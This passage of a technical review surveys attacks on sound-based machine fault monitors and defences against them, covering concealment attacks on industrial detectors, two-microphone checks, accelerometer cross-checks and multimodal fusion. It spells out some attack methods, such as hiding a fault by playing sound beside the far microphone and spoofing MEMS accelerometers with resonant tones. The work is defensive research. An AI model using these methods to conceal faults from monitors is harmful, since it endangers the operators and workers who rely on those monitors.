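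On the digits, this attack succeeded with perturbations 86% larger than before (about 5 dB), which people could begin to notice. The attacker didn't need the defender's training data, because a small separate set of digits worked just as well. Recordings of a machine running normally are even easier to get for anyone who can leave a microphone nearby.

Another of the ten methods seemed to work on images of digits because the border pixels in that dataset are nearly always exactly zero, and ordinary perturbations changed them. Tests on sound could have the same flaw. If a microphone records almost nothing above 7 kHz, an attack mixed in by software may add sound there that a detector would easily catch. When a loudspeaker plays the attack, the microphone removes those frequencies, so the detector can no longer use them.

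### Concealment in industrial systems

Anomaly detectors for water networks work much like those for machine sound, but they score readings from dozens of sensors instead of frequency bands. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked autoencoder detectors by replacing readings on their way to the detector. The table shows recall (the share of anomalous moments that the detector reported) when the attacker could change every reading.

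| Attack | Network with 43 readings | Network with 82 readings |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay of old normal readings | 0 | 0.07 |
| Search with full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Second autoencoder, without knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The attacker trained their own autoencoder on normal data to make anomalous readings look normal, which took about 5 milliseconds or less each time. The team also tested the attacks live on a water testbed, simulating the changes to the readings. The detector flagged four of five manipulations without concealment and none with it.

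Replay became much less effective when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. In the 43-reading network, the replayed values contradicted the genuine ones, so replay caused more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled about 40 readings.

A loudspeaker can reach every frequency band of a microphone at once, but it can't replace the sound the machine emits. Suppose a fault raises one band by 6 dB, and the attacker plays a recording of the healthy machine. If the recording is as loud as the healthy machine, the fault's excess relative to the other bands falls to 4 dB. At twice that amplitude, it falls to 2 dB. Reducing it to 1 dB takes a recording about 10 dB louder than the machine, which anyone nearby would hear. The total success of replay in a water network therefore does not carry over to sound. Subtler attacks, in which the attacker searches for any change the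 detector accepts, are a greater concern.

A second study, *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020), examined four industrial detectors of other designs. Three failed against crude forgeries, and in some cases replacing a reading with a constant value reduced recall to zero. The fourth withstood the attacks because it checked whether readings agreed with each other and with earlier ones. A single microphone allows fewer such checks, although a detector could check whether the frequency bands of a machine's sound rise and fall together, as they often do.

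*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Approximate Projection Autoencoder, which has two defences against an attacker who disguises anomalies as normal data with small perturbations. One defence adjusts the compressed code of each input so that the decoder rebuilds the input more accurately. This lowers the anomaly score, so this step alone can't expose a disguised fault. It could still help if it lowers the scores of normal data more than those of disguised faults, because the operator could then set a stricter threshold.

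None of these experiments used machine sound. *Anomalous Sound Detection with Machine Learning* (Nunes, 2021) reviews 31 studies from 2010 to 2020 and lists the performance measures each one used. These are ordinary measures such as AUC and error rates, with no test under attack. There seems to be no published attack since then on an anomaly detector trained only on normal machine sound, though the literature is scattered and one could easily go unnoticed. The closest are Ntalampiras's digital attacks on a monitor of fans and pumps, but they altered the spectrogram directly.

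### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

It seems natural that noticing an attack should be easier than giving the right answer despite it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a monitor can answer "healthy", "faulty" or "rejected", and no attack up to size $\varepsilon$ makes it give a wrong label. It may reject attacked recordings, but rejecting an untouched one counts as an error. From this monitor, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$:

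1. Run the monitor on the recording $\hat{x}$, which someone may have attacked. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search every possible recording within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the monitor accepts, and use the label of that recording.

The search always succeeds, because the original recording $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the monitor accepts it. The search may find a different recording $x'$, but this doesn't matter, since

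$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between two recordings. The monitor gives no wrong labels within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct.

A simple monitor might measure only the level in one frequency band, which is 0 dB in healthy machines and 6 dB in faulty ones. A classifier with a 3 dB threshold withstands shifts of just under 3 dB. A detector that accepts only levels very close to 0 or 6 dB withstands shifts of almost 6 dB.

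If the size of an attack is measured by its amplitude, halving it raises the SNR by 6 dB. A detector that resisted every attack at 20 dB SNR would imply the existence of a classifier that resisted every attack at 26 dB. The converse also holds, although the resulting detector may reject more clean recordings.

The search in step 2 would take far too long with a real network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr proposes using the proof to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. The construction needs no additional training data, and robust classifiers currently appear to be limited more by data than by computing power. A detector with extremely good results therefore implies a breakthrough in classification that its inventors probably did not intend to claim.

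Tramèr applied this check to 14 published image detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for one detector at a perturbation size of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best existing classifier reached only 30% at that size. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. When robustness was measured by mathematical proof instead of by attack, the results for detectors and classifiers matched the theory to within about two percentage points.

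Later work has tried to gain more from rejection by combining it with transduction, in which the model also learns from the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) builds on Tramèr's result to show that the combination can reduce the amount of training data needed for robustness, and reports supporting experiments. Transduction would be convenient for a machine monitor, which receives hours of unlabelled sound from the same machine. However, an attacker could influence what the monitor learns by playing sound quietly through a loudspeaker for weeks.

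### Does the proof apply to a loudspeaker?

The proof requires a distance measure that is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality used above. Tramèr notes that this excludes adversarial patches, which change a connected area of an image, because the usual measure of their size violates that inequality.

Whether the proof holds for played sound depends on how much the attacker knows. It holds for an attacker who can predict the machine's waveform and time the attack precisely, because its two requirements are met: the attacker can play any sound or its exact opposite, and the combined amplitude of two attacks played together is no larger than the sum of their separate amplitudes.

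An attacker who can't synchronise the attack with the machine can only raise the average energy in each band. They can turn a quiet recording into a loud one but not the reverse, so the distance between two recordings depends on the direction. The search in step 2 may then need to consider recordings with less energy than the original, which the attacker could never produce. A detector could mislabel those recordings and still be robust in practice, so detection might be considerably easier than the theorem suggests.

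However, this limit also helps ordinary classifiers. In the single-band example, an attacker who can only raise the level can't make a fault look healthy, whether or not the monitor has a reject option. The attacker can still make a healthy machine look faulty by raising its level by 6 dB, and neither design would detect this.

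## A second microphone away from the machine

With one microphone, neither a classifier nor an anomaly detector can determine whether the energy in a band came from the machine or a loudspeaker. A second microphone, placed further from the machine, adds information about where a sound originated. The 2026 DCASE machine-monitoring task supplied such paired recordings to help detectors handle ordinary factory noise. The task included no attacks, but the same pair of microphones could also help detect an attack sound.

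### The DCASE 2026 recordings

According to DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026), two synchronised microphones recorded each machine, one close to it and one further away. The organisers deliberately damaged machines to obtain clips of faulty ones, and played recorded factory noise from loudspeakers in the four corners of the room. The 2025 task had instead supplied recordings of the machine alone or the noise alone. Nishida and colleagues point out that a factory can make those only if it can stop the noise or the machine, whereas two microphones can record during production.

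Entrants developed their systems using sounds from a fan, a gearbox, a bearing, a slide rail, a valve and two sets of toy cars. Only the fan and one set of toy cars had real two-channel recordings. For the other five, the organisers measured impulse responses from the machine and from each corner loudspeaker to both microphones, and used these to simulate the two channels from older recordings. The final test used real recordings of five new machines: a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a dust-collecting blower.

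Each machine contributes three numbers to the official score: the AUC in the original conditions, the AUC in changed conditions, and the partial AUC for false-alarm rates up to 10%. The score is the harmonic mean of all $n$ numbers $a_i$,

$$\Omega = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/a_i}$$

which penalises a system that fails on any one machine. Guessing scores about 50%. The two baseline systems are the autoencoders from 2023, one scored by squared error and the other by Mahalanobis distance, and both ignore the far microphone.

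### How entrants used the far microphone

The winning team, Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026), trained a network to ignore noise, as described in *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*. They started from BEATs and EAT, two networks pre-trained on general audio, and added layers that compare the features of the near recording with those of the far one. They trained these layers in simulated rooms to reproduce the features of the clean sound, so the network learns to keep whatever is stronger at the near microphone.

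*Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection via EAT* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place system, which uses a Kalman filter. At each frequency, the filter continually estimates how sound at the far microphone relates to sound at the near one, predicts the noise in the near recording and subtracts it.

A simpler method is to subtract power. Kim (2026), in *Noise-Aware Reference Denoising for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, replaced the near power $P_n$ in each band and frame with

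$$\max\left(P_n - \alpha\, G\, P_f,\; 0.1\, P_n\right)$$

where $P_f$ is the power at the far microphone, $G$ is the usual ratio of near to far background noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. Kim estimated $G$ from the quietest moments of normal training clips. One version fixed $\alpha$ at 1.5, and a better one varied it from 1 to 4, subtracting more where noise dominated.

DCASE (2026) published the final scores. The development scores below come from the entrants and organisers, except for Wu and colleagues' score, which is calculated from their averages.

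| System | Use of the far microphone | Development score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimura and colleagues, winning entry | Trained network | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Kalman filter | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| Kim, best entry in development | Power subtraction | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Kim, best entry in the final test | Power subtraction and coherence | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Baseline, squared error | None | 56.7% | 59.8% |
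| Baseline, Mahalanobis distance | None | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Fujimura and colleagues placed first among 51 teams, which submitted 168 entries in total. About 100 entries ranked below the squared-error baseline, so a second microphone did not guarantee a better detector.

The ranking doesn't isolate the second microphone's contribution, because the entries differ in many other ways. Kim's development tests come closest to doing so. Averaged over ten random starting points for training, the same autoencoder scored 60.3% on the near channel alone, 62.7% with fixed subtraction and 63.7% with variable subtraction. The gain of 3.4 points is well above the variation between runs. But in the final test, Kim's entries did about as well as the squared-error baseline. That test had no near-only version of the same detector, so it is unclear whether the subtraction stopped helping or the autoencoder was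 a poor fit for the new machines. *Anomalous Sound Detection System for DCASE 2026 Task 2* (Chu and Qian, 2026) combined two-channel subtraction with EAT and reached 64.4%, so the method can work with a stronger detector.

Fujimura and colleagues also compared their networks with the single-channel originals. The score on the valve rose from 67% to 93% with BEATs and from 68% to 90% with EAT. Across the other six machine types, the average gain was only 0.6 points with BEATs and 2.0 with EAT. Unlike the originals, the new layers had been trained on noisy sound, so some of these gains may come from that training rather than the second microphone.

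### Level, delay and coherence

In open air, the amplitude of a sound falls in proportion to distance. If a source is $r_n$ from the near microphone and $r_f$ from the far one, the level difference between them is

$$\Delta L = 20 \log_{10} \frac{r_f}{r_n}$$

A machine 0.5 m from the near microphone and 4 m from the far one is 18 dB louder at the near microphone. An attacker's loudspeaker 5 m from the near microphone and 2 m from the far one is 8 dB quieter at the near microphone. Changing the loudspeaker's volume affects both channels equally, so the difference stays at −8 dB.

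A monitor records both sources together, so the level difference it measures falls between the values each source would give alone. The table shows this difference for a band where both sources are present, in open air, with background noise equally strong at both microphones. The SNR compares the levels of the machine and the attack at the near microphone.

| Attack | Rise at the near microphone, no noise | Level difference, no noise | Level difference, noise 10 dB below machine | Level difference, noise as strong as machine |
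|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 dB | 18.1 dB | 9.8 dB | 2.9 dB |
| 30 dB SNR | 0.004 dB | 16.6 dB | 9.6 dB | 2.9 dB |
| 20 dB SNR | 0.04 dB | 11.1 dB | 7.9 dB | 2.7 dB |
| 10 dB SNR | 0.4 dB | 2.3 dB | 2.1 dB | 1.1 dB |

In a quiet place, a pair of microphones is far more sensitive to an attack than a limit on band energy. An attack at 20 dB SNR barely changes the level at the near microphone but shifts the difference between the two microphones' levels by 7 dB. But when the noise is as strong as the machine's sound, the same attack shifts the difference by only 0.2 dB, which is less than the normal variation in a factory.

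The second cue is arrival time. The machine's sound reaches the far microphone 10.2 milliseconds after the near one, or 163 samples at 16,000 samples a second. The loudspeaker's sound reaches the far microphone 8.7 milliseconds before the near one. Software can find both delays by sliding one recording past the other and looking for shifts at which they match. Each match produces a peak whose height depends on the source's amplitude at both microphones, so an attack at 10 dB SNR produces a peak twice as high as the machine's in this example. A log-mel spectrogram is too coarse to reveal these delays, so the monitor has to keep both waveforms, recorded with a common clock. A steady tone also matches itself after every cycle, so the method works better on hiss, clicks and mixtures of many frequencies.

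Coherence measures how consistently the two recordings are related at one frequency:

$$|\Gamma|^2 = \frac{|S_{nf}|^2}{S_{nn}\, S_{ff}}$$

Here $S_{nn}$ and $S_{ff}$ are the average powers at the two microphones, and $S_{nf}$ is the average product of their signals, including the phase difference. Coherence is near 1 for a single source and, except at very low frequencies, near 0 for many independent sources around the room. High coherence therefore suggests a single dominant source, and the delay shows whether that source could be the machine.

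Kim tested a filter that suppressed coherent sound on the assumption that it was shared noise, but coherence alone doesn't indicate which source to remove. The filter raised the fan's score from 54% to 66%, but on average it barely improved on the near channel alone. On the valve it scored 52%, compared with 77% for subtraction.

### Echoes and ordinary noise

Echoes reach both microphones at similar strength, which reduces the level difference. Suppose the echoes in a workshop are as strong as the direct sound 1.5 m from a source. The machine is then 9.4 dB louder at the near microphone instead of 18 dB, and the loudspeaker is 1.6 dB quieter there instead of 8 dB. The gap between the machine's level difference and the loudspeaker's shrinks from 26 to 11 dB. Echoes also add false peaks to the delay measurement, and they lower the coherence when they last longer than the frames used to compute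 it.

The loudspeaker's −1.6 dB would look much like ordinary noise. On the five final-test machines, Kim measured ratios of near to far background noise between 0.74 and 2.08, which is −1.3 to +3.2 dB. A pair of microphones can therefore show that a sound probably didn't come from the machine, but not that someone played it to deceive the monitor, because a passing forklift would give the same result.

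Comparing the two microphones is still useful for checking alarms. If a monitor reports a bearing fault because of a tone at 96 Hz, the operator can compare that tone at both microphones. If it is equally loud at both, while the machine's other tones are much louder at the microphone near the machine, it probably comes from elsewhere. Rooms amplify some low frequencies at one position and weaken them at another, so the operator should first measure the usual difference in level between the microphones in each frequency band with the machine running.

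The pair of microphones helps less when an attack hides a fault. It can reveal outside sound in the bands where the fault would appear, but the monitor still has to recognise the fault underneath. A "recording not trustworthy" output would be appropriate here, but it would often give false warnings, as an anomaly detector does.

### Microphone arrays in voice assistants

Smart speakers already have several microphones, and researchers have used them to detect hidden commands. EarArray (2021) defends against DolphinAttack, which carries a voice command on ultrasound. People can't hear the ultrasound, but the microphone's electronics turn the command back into an audible-frequency signal. Ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound, so EarArray compares the command's strength at the device's microphones. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*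 (2023) reports that EarArray detected 99.0% of inaudible commands and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy.

The fading cue would help a machine monitor only against ultrasonic attacks. An audible attack fades at the same rate as the machine's sound, so the detection rate doesn't apply to it. Finding the direction of a source works for machines too, and should be easier for a pump bolted to the floor than for a person walking around a kitchen, because the pump's direction from the microphones never changes.

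ArrayID, another defence for smart speakers, uses differences between microphones to distinguish a live voice from a loudspeaker, relying partly on how a human mouth emits sound. A machine emits sound from its housing, pipes and base, often in a different pattern at each frequency, so an operator would have to learn the pattern for each machine. A small loudspeaker could have trouble imitating that pattern, but a loose panel or a new fault could also change it.

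*Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) is about locating the source of hostile tones that make storage devices vibrate until they fail to read or write data. It estimates that passive monitoring would take six to eight underwater microphones for each submerged unit. The attack harms the device directly instead of misleading a classifier, so the paper gives little evidence of how well locating the source would protect a machine monitor.

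### Attackers who know about the second microphone

The easiest way to imitate the machine's position is to put a loudspeaker beside it. A loudspeaker 0.6 m from the near microphone and 4.1 m from the far one matches the machine's delay and produces a level difference of 16.7 dB, close to the machine's 18 dB. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model to pass the position check, but has to reach the machine and leave a device where a maintenance worker might see it. Fujimura and colleagues' network would probably treat the loudspeaker's output as part of the machine's sound, since it learned to keep whatever is stronger at the near microphone.

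Two microphones also can't distinguish some positions. If they are 4 m apart in the example, sound from any point on a circle of about 0.5 m radius around the near microphone has exactly the same level difference and delay as sound from the machine. Placing the near microphone on a straight line between the machine and the far microphone reduces the circle to a single point. Even then, the delay for a loudspeaker 30 degrees off the line and 0.5 m from the near microphone differs from the machine's by less than three samples. A third microphone to one side would separate such positions better.

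Several loudspeakers could imitate the machine from a distance. With two, the attacker controls two signals, $d_1$ and $d_2$, which at each frequency produce

$$a_n = h_{1n} d_1 + h_{2n} d_2, \qquad a_f = h_{1f} d_1 + h_{2f} d_2$$

at the near and far microphones. In principle, the attacker can choose $d_1$ and $d_2$ so that $a_n$ and $a_f$ have the same relationship as the machine's own sound. This requires measuring all four paths $h$ and recording the machine at both microphone positions. It also requires precise timing, for the same reason that cancelling a sound does, and a person walking through the room could spoil the match. Playing unrelated noise from several places takes much less knowledge. It lowers the coherence and resembles ordinary factory noise, but it has to be loud enough to mask the fault.

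An attacker with the model's weights could optimise one sound for both channels, adding a penalty whenever the mixture fails the position check, as Carlini and Wagner did with a detector of adversarial images. The attacker would need to know both acoustic paths fairly well, along with the check. The same waveform has to work in both channels, which limits the attacker, but a two-channel network also gives the attacker a second input to manipulate.

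### Removing a fault by playing sound at the far microphone

Power subtraction lets an attacker hide a fault by playing sound beside the far microphone, a weakness that a single-microphone system doesn't have. Suppose that, in the band that reveals a fault, the machine's sound has a power of 1 at the near microphone and 1/64 at the far one. With $G = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, Kim's formula normally leaves 0.98. If a small loudspeaker beside the far microphone adds 0.6 to that channel only, the formula subtracts 0.92 and leaves 0.08, so the lower limit of 0.1 applies. The band drops by about 10 dB, enough to hide a fault that had raised it by 6 dB.

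Added sound alone normally couldn't lower the level in the band, but here the software lowers it in response to the attacker's sound. The attacker needs only to reach the far microphone, which may be easier to approach than the machine, and to know roughly which band matters. Wu and colleagues' filter should be harder to exploit this way because it subtracts only the part of the near recording that it can predict from the far one. Sound that never reaches the near microphone gives the filter little to subtract, although it could still drown out the noise the filter needs to measure.

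An operator can reduce this risk by using the far microphone to raise warnings and also classifying the near recording without subtraction. In the example, the fault would remain detectable in the unsubtracted recording, and the sudden rise at the far microphone would be easy to detect. Researchers could first test both uses with the DCASE impulse responses, replacing the factory noise from one corner loudspeaker with an optimised attack sound and measuring misses and false alarms with one microphone and with two. They would need extra measurements for loudspeakers beside the machine and beside the far microphone, the best positions for an informed attacker.

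## Checking the microphone against a vibration sensor

An attacker's loudspeaker can still affect every microphone when more are added. A sensor that measures something other than sound, such as vibration, is harder to affect with a loudspeaker, so the attacker may need another method to fool it.

### A three-layer check for 3D printers

In *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Feel No Evil, Print No Evil?*, Bayens, Le and colleagues (2017) built such a system for 3D printers. They assume an attacker has taken over the printer's internal software and changes the hidden filling of a part, for example to make a knee implant wear out early. The controlling computer still reports a correct print. The system checks the print in three ways that don't rely on the printer or the computer.

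The sound check works like a phone app that recognises songs. The software records one trusted print, cuts the recording into segments of 90 or 120 seconds, and stores the frequency peaks in each. A later print passes if its segments match the stored ones in the right order, with enough peaks in common. The motion check tracks the print head with a gyroscope and a position sensor. For the material check, the customer supplies plastic containing a marker, then uses Raman spectroscopy (which identifies a material by how it scatters laser light) or a CT scan to look for the marker in the finished part.

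| Check | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Wrong fillings in an asymmetrical part, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on three printers | Many wrong fillings in a part with repeated layers (AUC 0.78 at worst), and nearly everything in a noisy workshop (AUC about 0.5) |
| Motion | All 12 altered prints, with no false alarms on 10 correct ones | Changes to the outer shape, because the reconstructed path was warped |
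| Material | Marked plastic in every Raman sample, and steel markers inside a small implant in a CT scan | Anything deeper than 0.3 mm with Raman, and anything at all until the print was finished |

On a full-size knee implant, the sound check detected weak infill within six minutes, or 4% of the printing time. The noisy test used a different printer and recorder, so noise may not be the only reason the sound check failed there.

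Bayens and colleagues state that sound and motion together detect every malicious print, but they never ran both checks on the same print. For the motion test, a desktop machine traced single layers without plastic. They also mention no separate test set for the 22 motion prints, and a classifier can easily separate so few examples.

The attacker in these tests played no sound and did not try to evade several checks at once. Playing the trusted recording through a loudspeaker beside the printer would probably defeat the sound check, because the matching score counts peaks shared with that recording. The sound would not move the print head, so the motion check should still detect the wrong filling.

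### An alarm from either sensor, or from both

The obvious second sensor for a pump or a fan is an accelerometer fixed to the housing. *Acoustic-Based Machine Condition Monitoring* describes vibration measurement as the conventional method and microphones as the alternative where cost, space or reliability rules out contact sensors. Some operators who use microphones therefore can't add an accelerometer, or can afford one only on their most important machines.

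Anyone who can add an accelerometer has to decide how to combine its result with the microphone's. Suppose that without an attack, each sensor misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy clips, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the attack makes the microphone wrong every time but does not affect the accelerometer.

| Situation | Alarm if either sensor alarms | Alarm only if both do |
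|---|---|---|
| Faults missed, no attack | 1% | 19% |
| False alarms, no attack | 4% | 0.04% |
| Faults missed, attack hides every fault from the microphone | 10% | 100% |
| False alarms, attack forges a fault in every recording | 100% | 2% |

Accepting an alarm from either sensor protects against attacks that hide faults, but it lets the attacker stop the machine at will by forging alarms. If both sensors must agree, most forged alarms fail, but the attacker can hide every fault. Against each type of attack, the better of the two rules performs exactly as well as the accelerometer alone, because the microphone contributes nothing.

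If the accelerometer's 10% miss rate is random across clips, a lasting fault that it misses in one clip will show up in the next or the one after. If the 10% are faults that hardly shake the machine, the accelerometer will keep missing them, and an attacker who knows which faults these are has to fool only the microphone.

A third option is for the operator to stop the machine if both sensors alarm, send someone to inspect it if only one does, and let it run if neither does. With the same numbers, an attack that hides faults leads to an inspection for 90% of faulty clips, and the other 10% pass unnoticed. An attack that forges faults leads to an inspection for 98% of healthy clips and a needless stop for the other 2%.

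Flagging disagreement between the sensors handles both attacks fairly well, but it creates work because they disagree on 3.9% of healthy clips even without an attack. That is about 340 ten-second clips a day, so the operator would have to wait until the disagreement lasts for, say, most of ten minutes before sending an inspector. This is too slow for a cracked fan blade, for which stopping on an alarm from either sensor would be safer. The inspector also shouldn't rely on the same microphone, since the attack may still be playing.

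### Whether the sensors fail independently

The 1% in the table holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent, but a fault that makes little noise may also cause little vibration. If the sensors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both miss rises to 5.5%. If they miss exactly the same faults, it rises to 10%, and the second sensor does not reduce the number of missed faults.

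The figures under attack depend on a different assumption, that a loudspeaker can't disturb the accelerometer. This is roughly true for a heavy machine. Sound at 94 dB has a pressure of 1 pascal, so it pushes on a panel of 0.1 square metres with a force of 0.1 newtons. That accelerates a 20 kg pump, treated as a solid block, by about 0.0005 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). If the running pump vibrates at 0.1 g, its own motion is 200 times as strong. A thin cover would vibrate far more in response to the sound, so the accelerometer should sit on something solid, such as the bearing housing.

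Sound can also act on the vibration sensor itself. MEMS accelerometers, which are small and cheap, measure the movement of a tiny mass on springs inside a chip. A slight push at the mass's resonant frequency moves it a long way. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played tones between 2 and 30 kHz at 20 models of MEMS accelerometer. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings, and 13 gave readings with a constant error. Only three showed neither effect.

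This is a real exception to independence, but several things limit it:

- The loudspeaker was 10 cm from the sensor and produced about 110 dB, roughly as loud as a chainsaw. In open air the sound would be 20 dB weaker at 1 metre. If the sensor responds in proportion, a false reading of 1 g would shrink to 0.1 g.
- Most of the resonances were above 2.5 kHz, so a sound meant to imitate a low hum would not excite them. The attacker would need a second, piercing tone.
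- The three unaffected models were all designed for cars, and Trippel and colleagues note that most unaffected sensors were physically larger. Many industrial monitors use piezoelectric accelerometers, a different design that they did not test.

In a test with a vibrating platform, the sensor's output was the sum of the real vibration and the false signal. Sound can therefore make a healthy machine seem to shake, but it doesn't normally remove the shaking that a fault causes. An attacker who reaches both sensors could defeat the rule that requires two alarms by forging a fault on both. Hiding a fault from the rule that accepts either alarm would still be difficult, unless the false signal overloads the sensor's amplifier and distorts the real signal, or causes a network that analyses the vibration to misclassify it.

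### Protecting the accelerometer

Trippel and colleagues trace the fluctuating readings to weak filtering inside the sensor. Most of the sensor models they analysed took fewer than 1,500 readings a second, so they could not measure vibration above 750 Hz. A low-pass filter with a cutoff well below the resonance would remove the false signal without losing useful data. Filtering is harder in a sensor meant to measure vibration at several kilohertz, where some bearing faults appear first. Its maker could stiffen the springs to raise the resonant frequency, but that makes the sensor less sensitive.

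The constant readings come from amplifiers that can't handle the large swings at resonance. An amplifier with a wider range, or a filter in front of the amplifier, fixes this. Surrounding the sensor with sound-absorbing foam helps with both problems. Foam is too bulky for a phone but usually fits on a pump.

Sensors already in use may need a software remedy. One is to take readings in pairs, half a resonant cycle apart, and average each pair. If the resonance is at frequency $F$, a signal at frequency $f$ keeps the fraction

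$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi f}{2F}\right)\right|$$

of its amplitude. With a resonance at 3 kHz, a tone at exactly 3 kHz disappears, one at 3.15 kHz keeps 8%, and a real vibration at 100 Hz keeps 99.9%. The other software remedy adds a random delay before each reading and averages several readings, so the attacker can't match the timing.

Both methods reduced the false signal on the two sensors that Trippel and colleagues tried, but they tested an attack designed for ordinary sampling. Neither method helps when the amplifier overloads, and both need software that controls exactly when the sensor takes a reading. To check whether these defences are needed, an operator can switch the machine off, play a slow sweep of tones near the accelerometer, and watch its output.

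### Cameras and other shared weaknesses

Sound could disturb even a camera aimed at the machine. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) disturbed a webcam with tones below 200 Hz. They suggest that the tones made the camera's lightweight autofocus lens vibrate. An object-recognition network using the webcam's video detected nearly 10% fewer objects at 20 to 30 Hz and at 155 to 180 Hz.

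They expect such low tones to work at long range, but their experiment can't show this because they fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker. Much of the vibration probably reached it through the mount instead of the air. They tested no remedy, though a separate, padded mount would be an obvious option. Anything that touches the monitored machine could pose a similar problem. For example, vibration from a device clamped to a pump would reach both an accelerometer and a microphone, so their readings would agree.

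Research on self-driving cars shows that a single cause can fool several sensors at once. According to *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), these cars combine sensors on the assumption that a false object in one sensor's data will have no match in another's, so the car will reject it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and a later object that also fooled radar. This worked because an object's shape affects all three sensors. A loudspeaker across the room has no comparable effect on an accelerometer bolted to a pump, so the assumption is more reliable for pump monitoring than for self-driving cars.

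### Networks that follow the corrupted input

Many newer systems feed the microphone and vibration signals into one network, which learns how to combine them, instead of comparing two separate results. During ordinary training, both signals always come from the same machine in the same state, so the network gets very few examples in which they conflict.

Suppose a network computes a score from each sensor, about −1 for a healthy machine and +1 for a faulty one, and reports a fault if the sum is positive. A real fault gives a vibration score of +1. If an attack sound pushes the microphone's score to −5, the sum is −4 and the network reports a healthy machine. Limiting each score to between −1 and +1 would give a sum of 0, which at least shows that the sensors disagree.

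Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They used networks with three inputs and attacked one input at a time. The tasks were recognising actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound; detecting cars from a camera image and two depth maps; and judging the sentiment of film reviews from video, sound and text.

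Their defence adds a small network that looks for the odd one out. For $k$ inputs, it estimates the probability $o_i$ that input $i$ has been corrupted, and the probability $o_{k+1}$ that none has. The system then computes

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i \, e_i$$

where $e_i$ combines all inputs except input $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. If the small network is sure that the sound is corrupted, the result depends almost entirely on the other two inputs. Yang and colleagues trained these parts on attacks against the whole defended system, a limited form of adversarial training that leaves the networks processing each input unchanged.

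The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for cars, where it gives average precision. The last column gives the score of a network trained without the attacked input, which is roughly the best score a network could get by ignoring that input.

| Task and attacked input | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked | Without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
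| Kitchen actions, sound | 30.2 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars, camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.6 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Sentiment, sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 73.2 | 78.6 |

In the kitchen task, the ordinary network used sound, images and motion, but it got no answers right when only the sound was attacked. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks also gave 0.0% accuracy. The defence restored most of the accuracy that could be recovered, with little or no loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs.

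The attack was white-box and adaptive, which makes this result stronger evidence than most for combined sensors. However, it used only ten search steps, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used 250 when they re-tested an image defence. Yang and colleagues also changed the inputs digitally, leaving physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still attacks only one sensor at a time.

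The method does not transfer directly to one microphone and one accelerometer. With two inputs, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Adding a second microphone as the third input could make this worse, because a loudspeaker that fools both microphones would leave the accelerometer as the only sensor that disagrees. The motor's current would be a better third input, because sound has no obvious way to change it.

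Trusting whichever sensor is more confident doesn't solve the problem either. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested this approach on systems that combine text with other data. When one system's text input failed, the error rate was 45% whether or not the system weighted its inputs by confidence, because confidence in the failed input stayed high. Weighting each input by an estimate of its competence cut the error rate to 31%, but didn't help on another system. These were failures rather than attacks, and an attacker can deliberately aim for high confidence.

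### Recent tests with sound and vibration

Tests on machines show how much a monitor would lose if it could not use its microphone. In *Toward Multimodal Industrial Fault Analysis*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a factory conveyor with three sound recorders and four vibration channels. Two loudspeakers played real factory noise for part of the time. The conveyor had four kinds of fault: a misaligned guide rail, a dry chain, a loose chain and a foreign object in the mechanism.

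They first built anomaly detectors from six existing audio networks. The table shows the AUC.

| Network | Sound | Vibration | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| CED | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
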